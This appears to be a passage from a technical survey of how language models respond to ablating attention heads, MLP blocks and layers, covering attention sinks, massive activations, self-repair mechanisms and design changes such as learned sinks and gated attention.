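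$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after the removal. If a text followed the intact model's predictions exactly, this divergence would equal the added loss in nats. The largest value for any head was 0.005, in layer 11, which would raise perplexity by about 0.5%. A tenfold rise needs 2.3 nats.

Bell reports that removing the MLP block in the same layer had an effect about 24 times larger. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block also has exactly 24 times as many weights as a head (two matrices of 768 × 3,072, compared with four of 768 × 64), so the comparison does not show that MLP weights matter more than attention weights. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) gives divergences of 0.21 to 0.41 for the same MLP block, which are 42 to 83 times the largest divergence for a head but still far below the catastrophic range.

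*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (Ryu, 2023) reports the closest case to a catastrophic single-head ablation in GPT-2 small. Removing head 10 of layer 0 raised average surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word, from 5.47 to 7.27. Ryu defines surprisal in bits, so perplexity rose about 3.5-fold. Even if the unit were nats, the rise would be sixfold.

This is hard to reconcile with Bell's results, where no head in layer 0 had a divergence above 0.0021. The results may differ because Bell's study concentrates on the last token of short passages. Removing a head only at that token would leave its contributions to all earlier tokens intact.

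*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, also found smaller effects for heads than for MLP layers. The researchers first estimated how much each component directly raised the logit of the wrong sign. In Llama and Qwen, the strongest head contributed between one-seventh and one-half as much as the strongest MLP layer. In Phi, one head contributed more than any MLP layer, at 2.89 logits on one task, but removing it changed the result by only 0.46, and that effect disappeared on a second run. A component's direct contribution can therefore be much larger than the effect of removing it.

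### Why sink heads are cheap to remove

A head that mostly attends to the sink adds very little to the residual stream, so removing it changes little. Removing the sink token, by contrast, forces every such head to attend to other tokens, whose value vectors are much longer. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46% of the 1,024 heads count as sinks at the strict threshold, so removing the sink token would make about 470 heads add unwanted content to the residual stream.

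In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the heads with the highest sink scores hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing heads with low sink scores sometimes lowered accuracy, especially in Gemma-3-4B. Sok and colleagues attribute Gemma's greater sensitivity to its having fewer heads (272, compared with more than 1,000 in each of the others), but the models differ in many other ways.

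Severe damage may not show up in multiple-choice accuracy, so their perplexity results are more informative. Pruning heads by sink score at a 25% ratio raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55, a Δ of 0.43. At 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's perplexity rose only from 10.21 to 11.27. Neither removal was catastrophic, although each took out many heads at once.

A head that is inactive on one kind of text may matter on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, which attends to the attention sink on Wikipedia text but is active on computer code from GitHub. Zeroing its output clearly raised the loss only on the code. A pruning test on Wikipedia text alone would wrongly mark this head as useless.

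If removing heads does little damage, that also doesn't prove the model had more heads than it needed. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) argues that many sink heads in the BLOOM models are a defect caused by ALiBi, a scheme that lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. These heads cluster where the penalty is steepest, and the researchers report that repairing them improved the model's behaviour. On this view, the heads do nothing useful because training failed to make use of them.

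### Removing one head in the name task

Researchers often study heads with the indirect-object task. In "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the next word should be "Mary". The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, so a negative score means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) used this task to compare three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how far removing the most important head lowered the score, and how many removals it took to do 80% damage.

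| Model | Score before | Fall from top head | Fall as share of score | Removals for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 37% | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 57% | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 46% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 0.772 | 198% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 1.860 | 136% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.948 | 120% | 1 |

Scores fall four to eight times as far in Qwen2.5 models as in Pythia models of similar size. But the Qwen2.5 models start from higher scores, and as a share of the starting score their falls are only 2.4 to 5.3 times larger.

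Venkatesh ranked the heads on just 20 sentences. In a separate check, removing the top head lowered the score by 137.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 175.3% in the 1.5B model, so the wrong name became more likely than the correct one in both. In the 7B model, the score fell by 89.6% and the correct name remained slightly more likely.

None of these models was very good at the task to begin with. A score of 0.389 means the correct name is only about 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one, so a fairly small change can reverse the preference.

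### Does grouped-query attention concentrate a function?

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention. In ordinary multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, each head has its own query, key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head, so removing a key-value head disables every query head in its group. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so each group has 6 query heads. In the 0.5B and 7B models, each group has 7.

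The published head numbers suggest that each removal in Qwen2.5 disabled a whole group. For a second task, recalling facts, Venkatesh lists the top heads as head 7 in the 0.5B model, head 6 in the 1.5B and head 0 in the 7B. Heads are numbered from zero, so each of these is the first in its group. This would happen by chance about once in 300 times, but we would expect it if all the heads in a group had the same score and the software listed the first.

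If so, "one head" in Qwen2.5 means six or seven query heads, while the same damage in Pythia took only two to five. Counted in query heads, the name task would be at least as concentrated in Pythia as in Qwen2.5. Factual recall still looks more concentrated in Qwen2.5, where one removal was enough. The three Pythia models took 50 to 135 removals on facts that all three could recall. But for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's table gives one removal for this result and its text gives eight.

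Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Results in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) suggest that training matters even when the design is the same. Mishra scored each head by how much removing it raised the loss on the model's final answer. One head accounted for 97% of the total score in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek derived from Qwen2.5, but the top head in the closely matched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct accounted for only 26%. Both totals are very small, so these shares are not a precise measure of concentration.

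The models that Sok and colleagues tested also use grouped-query attention, and most of their query heads were harmless to remove. Sharing keys and values therefore does not make individual query heads indispensable. This does not directly contradict Venkatesh, because Sok and colleagues left the shared keys and values in place.

The results support the claim that size alone does not determine how many heads a task depends on. Among the three Pythia models, the number of head removals needed in the name task falls from 5 to 2 and then rises to 3 as size increases. To show that grouped-query attention causes the concentration, researchers would have to train models that are identical except for that feature and remove the same number of query heads from each.

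### An early head that many tasks may need

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most damaging removal was in layer 0 for both the name task and factual recall. A head in layer 0 receives only unprocessed token embeddings, so it probably provides something many later computations need rather than performing both tasks by itself.

Removing attention heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy on factual recall by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm in the name task, so the choice of head matters, but the damage may not be limited to these tasks. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text after removing the same layer 0 heads would show whether it is.

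Mishra reports that removing one query head from the 1.5B reasoning model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60.4% to 2.6%. Removing one head from the 7B version cut accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%.

Mishra calls this experiment preliminary and draws no conclusion from it. The comparison used only three random early heads in each model, and ablating just one of the three in the 7B model caused a 45-percentage-point drop. The experiment also did not distinguish poor reasoning from broken text. These heads are good candidates for a catastrophic single-head ablation, but confirming one would require measuring perplexity.

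If ablating a single attention head is catastrophic, massive activations could be the reason. In some models, a single early head might contribute most of the signal that causes the first token to trigger them. Removing that head would then have much the same effect as removing a super weight. Checking whether massive activations still appear without the head would test this.

By contrast, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found heads that seem task-specific. Zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6% and its arithmetic score by 60.2%, but its general score by only 1.0%. Mean-ablation gave similar results, so the damage was not due to replacing the heads' outputs with zeros. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6%.

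### Removing five induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures this ability with a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first block is unpredictable, but a model that can copy should predict the second block well. The induction gain is the drop in loss from the first block to the second, which is 12.4 nats in GPT-2 small.

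Wang then mean-ablated the five heads that behaved most like induction heads in each of six models.

| Model | Total heads | Induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% |

The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence about induction heads, because removing random sets of 32 heads from that model destroyed about as much of the gain. Within the other families, the larger models lost less, but removing five heads takes away a smaller share of a larger model's heads. Across families, Pythia-2.8B lost far more than GPT-2 medium despite having more heads.

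Rivière and Trott (2025) found a similar pattern with ambiguous words. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, they removed heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that clarifies its meaning. The damage to the model's ability to separate the meanings was clearer in Pythia-14M than in Pythia-410M.

Wang also found that removing a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small, including the five induction heads, destroyed 94.7% of the gain. Removing one of the other 25 heads, which attends to the previous token, destroyed 1.9%, and removing only the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, nearly five times the sum. As with the critical neuron sets, testing the parts separately misses most of the dependence.

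Removing all 30 heads, a fifth of the total in GPT-2 small, had much less effect on ordinary text, adding 0.51 nats to the loss and multiplying perplexity by 1.7. Deleting the 2 of 768 residual-stream channels with the largest typical activations added 4.2 nats and multiplied perplexity by 67.

### Removing whole layers

Most layers can be removed individually with little effect on perplexity. In *No Free Swap* (2026), removing layer 5, 13 or 15 from the 24-layer GPT-2 medium raised perplexity by only 5.1% to 6.5%. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested the removal of 31 layers in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and for 21 of them perplexity rose by less than 0.5.

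Layers 0 and 1 of Llama-2-7B were the exceptions, and the study describes their removal as catastrophic. Layer 1 writes the massive activations, so removing it should be at least as harmful as zeroing them. Layer 0 must matter for some other reason, perhaps because later layers rely on its processed version of each token rather than the raw embedding. The first MLP of GPT-2 small probably has a similar role, since interpretability researchers often treat it as an extension of the token embeddings.

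Late layers can matter when several are removed together. Removing the last four layers gave a perplexity of 62 in a 32-layer Mistral model and 2,467 in a Qwen model. Removing four randomly chosen layers from the Mistral model gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7, so the number of layers removed is a poor predictor of the damage.

Hybrid models combine standard attention with another mechanism that moves information between tokens, so the effects of removing each can be compared. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing all standard attention from Qwen3.5-0.8B raised perplexity 82-fold, while removing its linear attention, a cheaper variant without the softmax, raised it 35,200-fold. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing all standard attention raised perplexity only 3.2-fold, while removing the alternative mechanism raised it 53-fold. Removing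 every standard attention head is therefore not always catastrophic if the model has another way to move information between tokens.

Neighbouring layers seem to share some of their work. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) found that removing two nearby layers together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Replacing each removed group's contribution with its mean did not eliminate the extra damage, so unusual activation values do not explain it. In Qwen3-1.7B and a Llama model, the extra damage was greater for layers with more similar representations, even after accounting for the distance between them. The relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in Qwen3-14B, and absent in Gemma.

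## How the rest of the network compensates for damage

In self-repair, unlike in redundancy, other components change their outputs after a component is removed, which offsets part of the damage. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to measure these outputs before and after the removal.

### Direct logit attribution

The usual measurement is direct logit attribution. Because the final residual stream is a sum, each component has its own share of every logit. If component $i$ adds the vector $c_i$ at the last token, its direct contribution to the logit of token $y$ is

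$$a_i = \frac{w_y \cdot c_i}{S}$$

where $w_y$ is the row for token $y$ in the model's final matrix, and $S$ is the scale by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The formula leaves out anything the component achieves by influencing later components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this quantity to define self-repair after the removal of a head:

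$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta a_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If no other component reacted to its removal, the logit would fall by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by more than 0.5, the self-repair is negative because later components do worse without the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

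Redundancy scores zero on this measure. If two heads each add 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and one is ablated, that logit falls by the full 0.5, although the other head's 0.5 may be enough to keep the correct answer ranked first.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task. Three heads, which they called "name movers", copy the correct name to the output. When they mean-ablated all three at once, the score fell by only 5%. They then searched for heads that had begun to write the name and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled name movers in the intact model, while the others behaved in various ways, such as copying both names equally.

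*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same circuit again. Removing the name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29 (11%), while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the score by a further 0.57. This is good evidence of self-repair, since holding these heads fixed would have had no effect if their outputs had not changed. But 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 that the heads had added, so other components probably made up the rest.

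Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so backups can form without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and resample-ablated one layer at a time at the last token. When they ablated the attention block of layer 18, for example, the attention block of layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

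Late MLP blocks compensated differently, by lowering the logit of the most likely token less than they do in the intact model. At middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

### Partial, noisy repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether models compensate for the loss of a single head on ordinary text. They resample-ablated heads in several model families, using a million tokens for the Pythia models, and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, and ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

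Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the scale changes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds, the correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta a_{\text{head}}$$

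For example, if a logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and the scale shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the loss.

How often the scale shrank depended on the ablation method. For one head of Pythia-160M, it shrank at 91% of the selected tokens after resample-ablation and at all of them after zero-ablation.

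Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, and they advise treating the figure as a rough indication. It is probably too high because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, so tokens where normalisation made things worse counted as zero.

Much of the remaining repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most restored at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons compensate on different texts. When one head was removed from Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens.

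Rushing and Nanda also informally observed that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to be repaired. They suggest that some functions may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them.

### Copy suppression and other opposing components

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one kind of opposing component works. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a repeat of "love". Head 7 of layer 10 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on general web text.

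In the indirect-object task, the same behavior suppresses the correct name, because that name has also appeared earlier. Once the name movers are ablated, the name is no longer strongly predicted, so the head suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name once the name movers stop copying it.

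Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all of this is the release of an opposition that exists in the intact model. They gave four models true and false statements to judge and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then weakened or reversed that signal by degrees and measured how much later neurons and other directions supported the verdict:

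$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. A line fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these directions respond in proportion to the signal rather than switching on when it fails.

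The straight line is good evidence against a switch, but it does not show that a component opposed the answer before the ablation. If $\text{own}_r$ is 2 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 once the signal is gone, as a pure backup would. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together favoured the correct name even before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues measure effects through later components as well as direct ones, so the two results are compatible, but they don't support the claim that all repair comes from components ceasing to oppose the answer.

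Opposition between components is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream during ordinary use. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added, with typical cosine similarities between −0.3 and −0.15. The reversal grew when the earlier layer added more. Removing a layer in such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. This cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still shows self-repair.

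### An exact account of repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, combine these mechanisms in one account and compare it across model sizes. They use the indirect-object task and its usual score, the correct name's lead in logits. Call the score $m$, and let $a_i$ be the direct contribution of head or MLP block $i$ to it, always calculated with the intact model's normalisation scale. Then

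$$m = \sum_i a_i + u$$

where $u$ is everything the contributions leave out, such as the token's embedding. Now damage a set of heads $T$ that retrieve the name. Every $a_i$ can change, and so can $u$, which also absorbs the effect of a changed normalisation scale. Sorting the components into the damaged heads, the copy-suppression heads (CS) and all the others gives

$$\Delta m = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in T} \Delta a_i}_{-D} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{CS}} \Delta a_i}_{R} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{others}} \Delta a_i}_{B} + \underbrace{\Delta u}_{N}$$

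The harm to the output is the fall in the score, $H = -\Delta m$, so

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The harm equals the contribution removed, minus the suppression released, minus the backup response, minus the change due to normalisation. This equation is true by definition, because the normalisation term $N$ is whatever the other terms leave over, so only the sizes of the terms are informative. In GPT-2 XL, for example, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response and 0.14 from normalisation.

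$B$ is the net effect of heads that compensate for the damage and heads that do worse because they depended on the damaged ones. A small $B$ could therefore mean little compensation, or a lot of compensation offset by a lot of further damage.

### Six Pythia models with the same damage

Gupta and colleagues zeroed retrieval heads in order of contribution, weakening the last one where necessary, until each model had lost roughly 0.8 logits. They matched the loss because the ten strongest heads contribute between about 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model, so removing ten from each would not be a fair comparison. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and measured the effects on 2,000 others.

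| Model | Removed (D) | Suppression released (R) | Response of other heads | Response of MLP blocks | Normalisation (N) | Harm (H) | H as share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
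| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

The backup response $B$ is the sum of the two middle columns. The three smaller models compensated for all of the damage and scored slightly higher than before the ablation. In the 12B model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output.

Repair seems to drop abruptly with model size rather than decline gradually. It is complete in models up to 1.4B parameters and much weaker from 2.8B, with no steady trend among the smaller models and little difference between the two largest. The two groups also differ in depth, with at most 24 layers in the smaller models and at least 32 in the larger ones.

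#### Less suppression to release

Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the decline to copy suppression. The suppression heads lower the score by about 1.1 logits (25% of its value) in the intact 410M model but by only 0.2 (5%) in the 12B model, so reducing their suppression after damage can recover much less of the score.

This explains why the 410M model differs from the 12B, but it doesn't explain the step. The 1B and 1.4B models released almost no suppression and still repaired all the damage, because other heads responded strongly. Between 1.4B and 2.8B, released suppression rose, while the other heads' response fell from 0.75 to 0.09.

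The fall from 25% to 5% may also be partly due to how the heads were selected. Gupta and colleagues counted exactly two suppression heads in every model, although the 12B has nearly four times as many heads as the 410M. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, this count would miss some of it. Any suppression the missed heads released would be counted in the backup response instead, so the figures for total harm would still be correct.

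They suggest that smaller models need suppression because these models overshoot. When they converted the residual stream into a score after every layer, the four smaller models favoured the correct name more strongly at some middle layer than at the end, while the 6.9B and 12B models peaked at the output. In models they followed through training, overshoot and suppression tended to develop together, though this does not show that one caused the other. The overshoot also depends on the choice of score, since it disappeared in all six models when they compared the correct name with the average of all other vocabulary tokens.

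#### More backup heads, but less net repair

Gupta and colleagues also counted the heads needed to account for 90% of the positive backup response, then held those heads at their original outputs to measure how much the damage increased.

| Model | Backup heads | Share of all heads | Harm as measured | Harm with backups held fixed | Harm with backups and suppression held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
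| 410M | 9 | 2.3% | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 1 | 0.8% | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 3.6% | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 1.9% | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 3.1% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 34 | 2.4% | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response at 1B, while it took 34 heads to do so at 12B. Yet the 12B model repaired much less of the damage, which is evidence against the idea that spreading a function over more parts makes a model sturdier. Relative to the number of heads in each model, the response was about as spread out at 410M (9 of 384 heads) as at 12B (34 of 1,440).

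The backup heads in the larger models protect the answer. Holding them fixed at 12B increased the harm by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that harmful changes in other heads may partly cancel the helpful ones. If so, larger models would have more harmful changes rather than weaker helpful ones.

In the 1B model, the two kinds of repair can substitute for each other. Its one backup head supplied most of a 1.11-logit response, yet holding that head fixed raised the harm by only 0.10 logits. Holding the suppression heads fixed as well raised it by another 0.94. The backup head probably restores the name before the suppression heads read it, so they keep suppressing it, whereas they suppress it less when the backup head can't respond. The near-zero release of suppression at 1B therefore doesn't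 mean that the model lacked this form of repair.

Holding heads fixed can itself cause harm, however. In the three largest models, holding both groups fixed caused more harm than the original damage would have done if the network had not responded, and at 2.8B it caused twice as much. The combination of missing retrieval heads and unchanged backups must have disrupted later components, so the extra harm is only a rough measure of what the backups had repaired.

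To test what the backup heads respond to, Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads but left it in place for the rest of the model. The suppression heads suppressed less, as expected, but the backup heads hardly responded, so they seem to react to wider changes in the model and not just to the missing name signal.

### OPT models, quantisation and pruning

Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the analysis in OPT, another family of models, at four sizes from 125M to 6.7B. With 0.5 logits removed, released suppression offset a smaller share of the loss as size increased, and at 6.7B the suppression heads made the loss slightly worse. This confirms the trend in one term of the equation but doesn't show how much total harm an ablation causes at each size, because the backup response could offset the remaining loss.

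The quantisation experiment measures total harm. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, which damages heads without removing them. When the retrieval heads' weights were rounded to 4 bits, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily, and from 41% to 98% across the OPT models.

When heads were quantised, even the 410M model repaired less than half of the loss, although it had repaired all of the damage from ablation. How much a model repairs evidently depends on the kind of damage. The loss was also less closely matched across model sizes. Gupta and colleagues aimed for a loss of 0.5 logits, but Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B never reached it, even with 40 and 170 heads quantised respectively.

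The pruning experiments removed half of the heads in each Pythia model. With masks selected because they happened to include many of the ten strongest retrieval heads, repair declined with model size but stayed positive. With ordinary random masks, repair was close to zero and showed no consistent trend with size. Random masks also remove heads that could have helped with the repair. Ordinary random masks are closer to what a compression method does when it isn't aimed at one task, so the pruning results give little reason to expect ordinary compression to hurt large models more than small ones.

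### Are larger models more brittle?

The study's evidence comes from one task with templated sentences, although its title suggests a general rule. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this narrow scope, and also that they simulated compression and always spared the suppression heads. Real compression could damage those heads too, which might remove the smallest model's main advantage.

The confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. With only one model of each size, some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance in training, especially since repeated training runs of Pythia-410M did not all give the same result.

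The harm is also small in absolute terms. Pythia-12B normally scores about 4.3 on this task, which makes the correct name roughly 75 times as likely as the wrong one. After the damage it scores about 3.7, and the correct name is still about 40 times as likely. "Brittle" here means only that more of a modest loss reaches the model's output.

Matching the removed contribution also tests a narrower question than the title implies, namely what happens after two models lose equal amounts of direct support for an answer. Deleting the same number of heads from each model may remove a smaller share of the larger model's support. In the GPT-2 family, for instance, removing five induction heads reduced copying ability much less in the larger models.

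Within these limits, the result shows that having more heads, and more heads that respond to damage, does not guarantee better repair. It also shows that a harmless ablation in a small model is poor evidence that damaging the same function in a large model is safe.

### Why a lost sink is different

These repair experiments say little about massive activations and attention sinks. In the indirect-object task, the damaged heads write almost directly to the answer, and other heads can still find the name in the text and copy it. A massive activation is at the first token, where it has no direct contribution to predictions made later in the text. It can only affect them through attention. Removing it gives a $D$ of zero, and the equation becomes

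$$H = -R - B - N$$

The whole collapse then appears as a negative response by the rest of the network. McGrath and colleagues saw a milder version of this in early layers, which contributed almost nothing directly to the output but had large effects on it when ablated. They ablated those layers only at the last token, so any massive activation at the first token stayed intact.

The components that might repair the damage depend on the sink themselves. Backup heads can replace name movers because the rest of the model still works, but losing a sink can disrupt hundreds of heads across nearly every layer. The middle layers also normally write too little to the massive channels to rebuild the sink.

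In the name task, normalisation helps after the loss of a name mover because it amplifies a residual stream that still mostly points to the right answer. When the first token loses its massive activations, normalisation makes the damage worse because it amplifies content that later heads normally never receive.

Adjacent layers don't seem to correct each other at the BOS token either. Patrawala and colleagues counted how often a layer clearly reversed the previous one in Llama-3.1-8B. They found no reversals there, compared with an average of 7.6 at the word "sustainability" and 12.4 at a newline.

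The measured damage from removing a super weight already accounts for any self-repair, because every later layer could have compensated for the loss. The closest known case of successful compensation is gpt-oss-20b, whose learned sinks absorbed part of the attention that the first token lost. Those sinks were part of the model's design before the damage occurred.

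## Training and design choices that create or remove the dependence

Models of the same size can have massive activations or lack them, depending on their design and training. Researchers have suppressed these activations by changing attention, normalisation, gradients or the optimiser, often with little loss in performance. It is much less clear whether removing a single component from such models would still make them fail catastrophically.

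### Somewhere else for surplus attention

The most direct remedy is to give heads an alternative to the first token. In the small GPT-2 model that Sun, Chen and colleagues trained without massive activations, each head's learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ enter the attention formula like this:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

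The pair works like an extra token that every position can attend to.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in GPT-2 and extended it to a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model. In GPT-2, the massive activations shrank again, but the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test, throughout training. In the Llama-style model, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. Attention concentrated on the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6, then returned to the BOS token.

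The median activation in that model also rose, from 0.8 to 3.1, so the largest activation was 488 times the median instead of 1,770 times. That ratio is below the usual threshold of 1,000, even though the largest activation had not shrunk.

The Llama design alone can't explain the failure, because an extra key with a value vector of zero worked in the small Llama-style models of Gu and colleagues. Perhaps $v'$ grew too long during training to serve as a sink, but this is untested. The bias worked better when Owen and colleagues combined it with a method that keeps the weights' variance near a target. The largest activation fell to 158, and average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.0%. The second method accounts for most of the improvement, since by itself it gave a largest activation of 235 and an average accuracy of 52.5%.

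OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a simpler alternative, a learned sink logit $b$ in each head. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, its attention weight is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This is equivalent to adding a key whose value vector is zero, so the weights on real tokens can sum to much less than one. If the exponentiated scores of the real tokens add up to 1 and $b$ is 3, the weights on those tokens sum to about 0.05.

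Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that gpt-oss has neither sinks at real tokens nor massive activations. However, Aleksandrov and colleagues found two experts with extremely large outputs in gpt-oss-20b. The model comes in two sizes, so the studies may have examined different versions. Learned sinks may not always prevent massive activations from forming, but they seem to make these activations less necessary, since removing the two experts did not hurt performance on a labelling task.

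### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, let each head turn its own output down. If $Y$ is the head's usual output and $X$ the normalised input at the current token, the new output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

where $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and the sigmoid $\sigma$ returns values between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to add can close its gate, and then it no longer matters where its attention goes.

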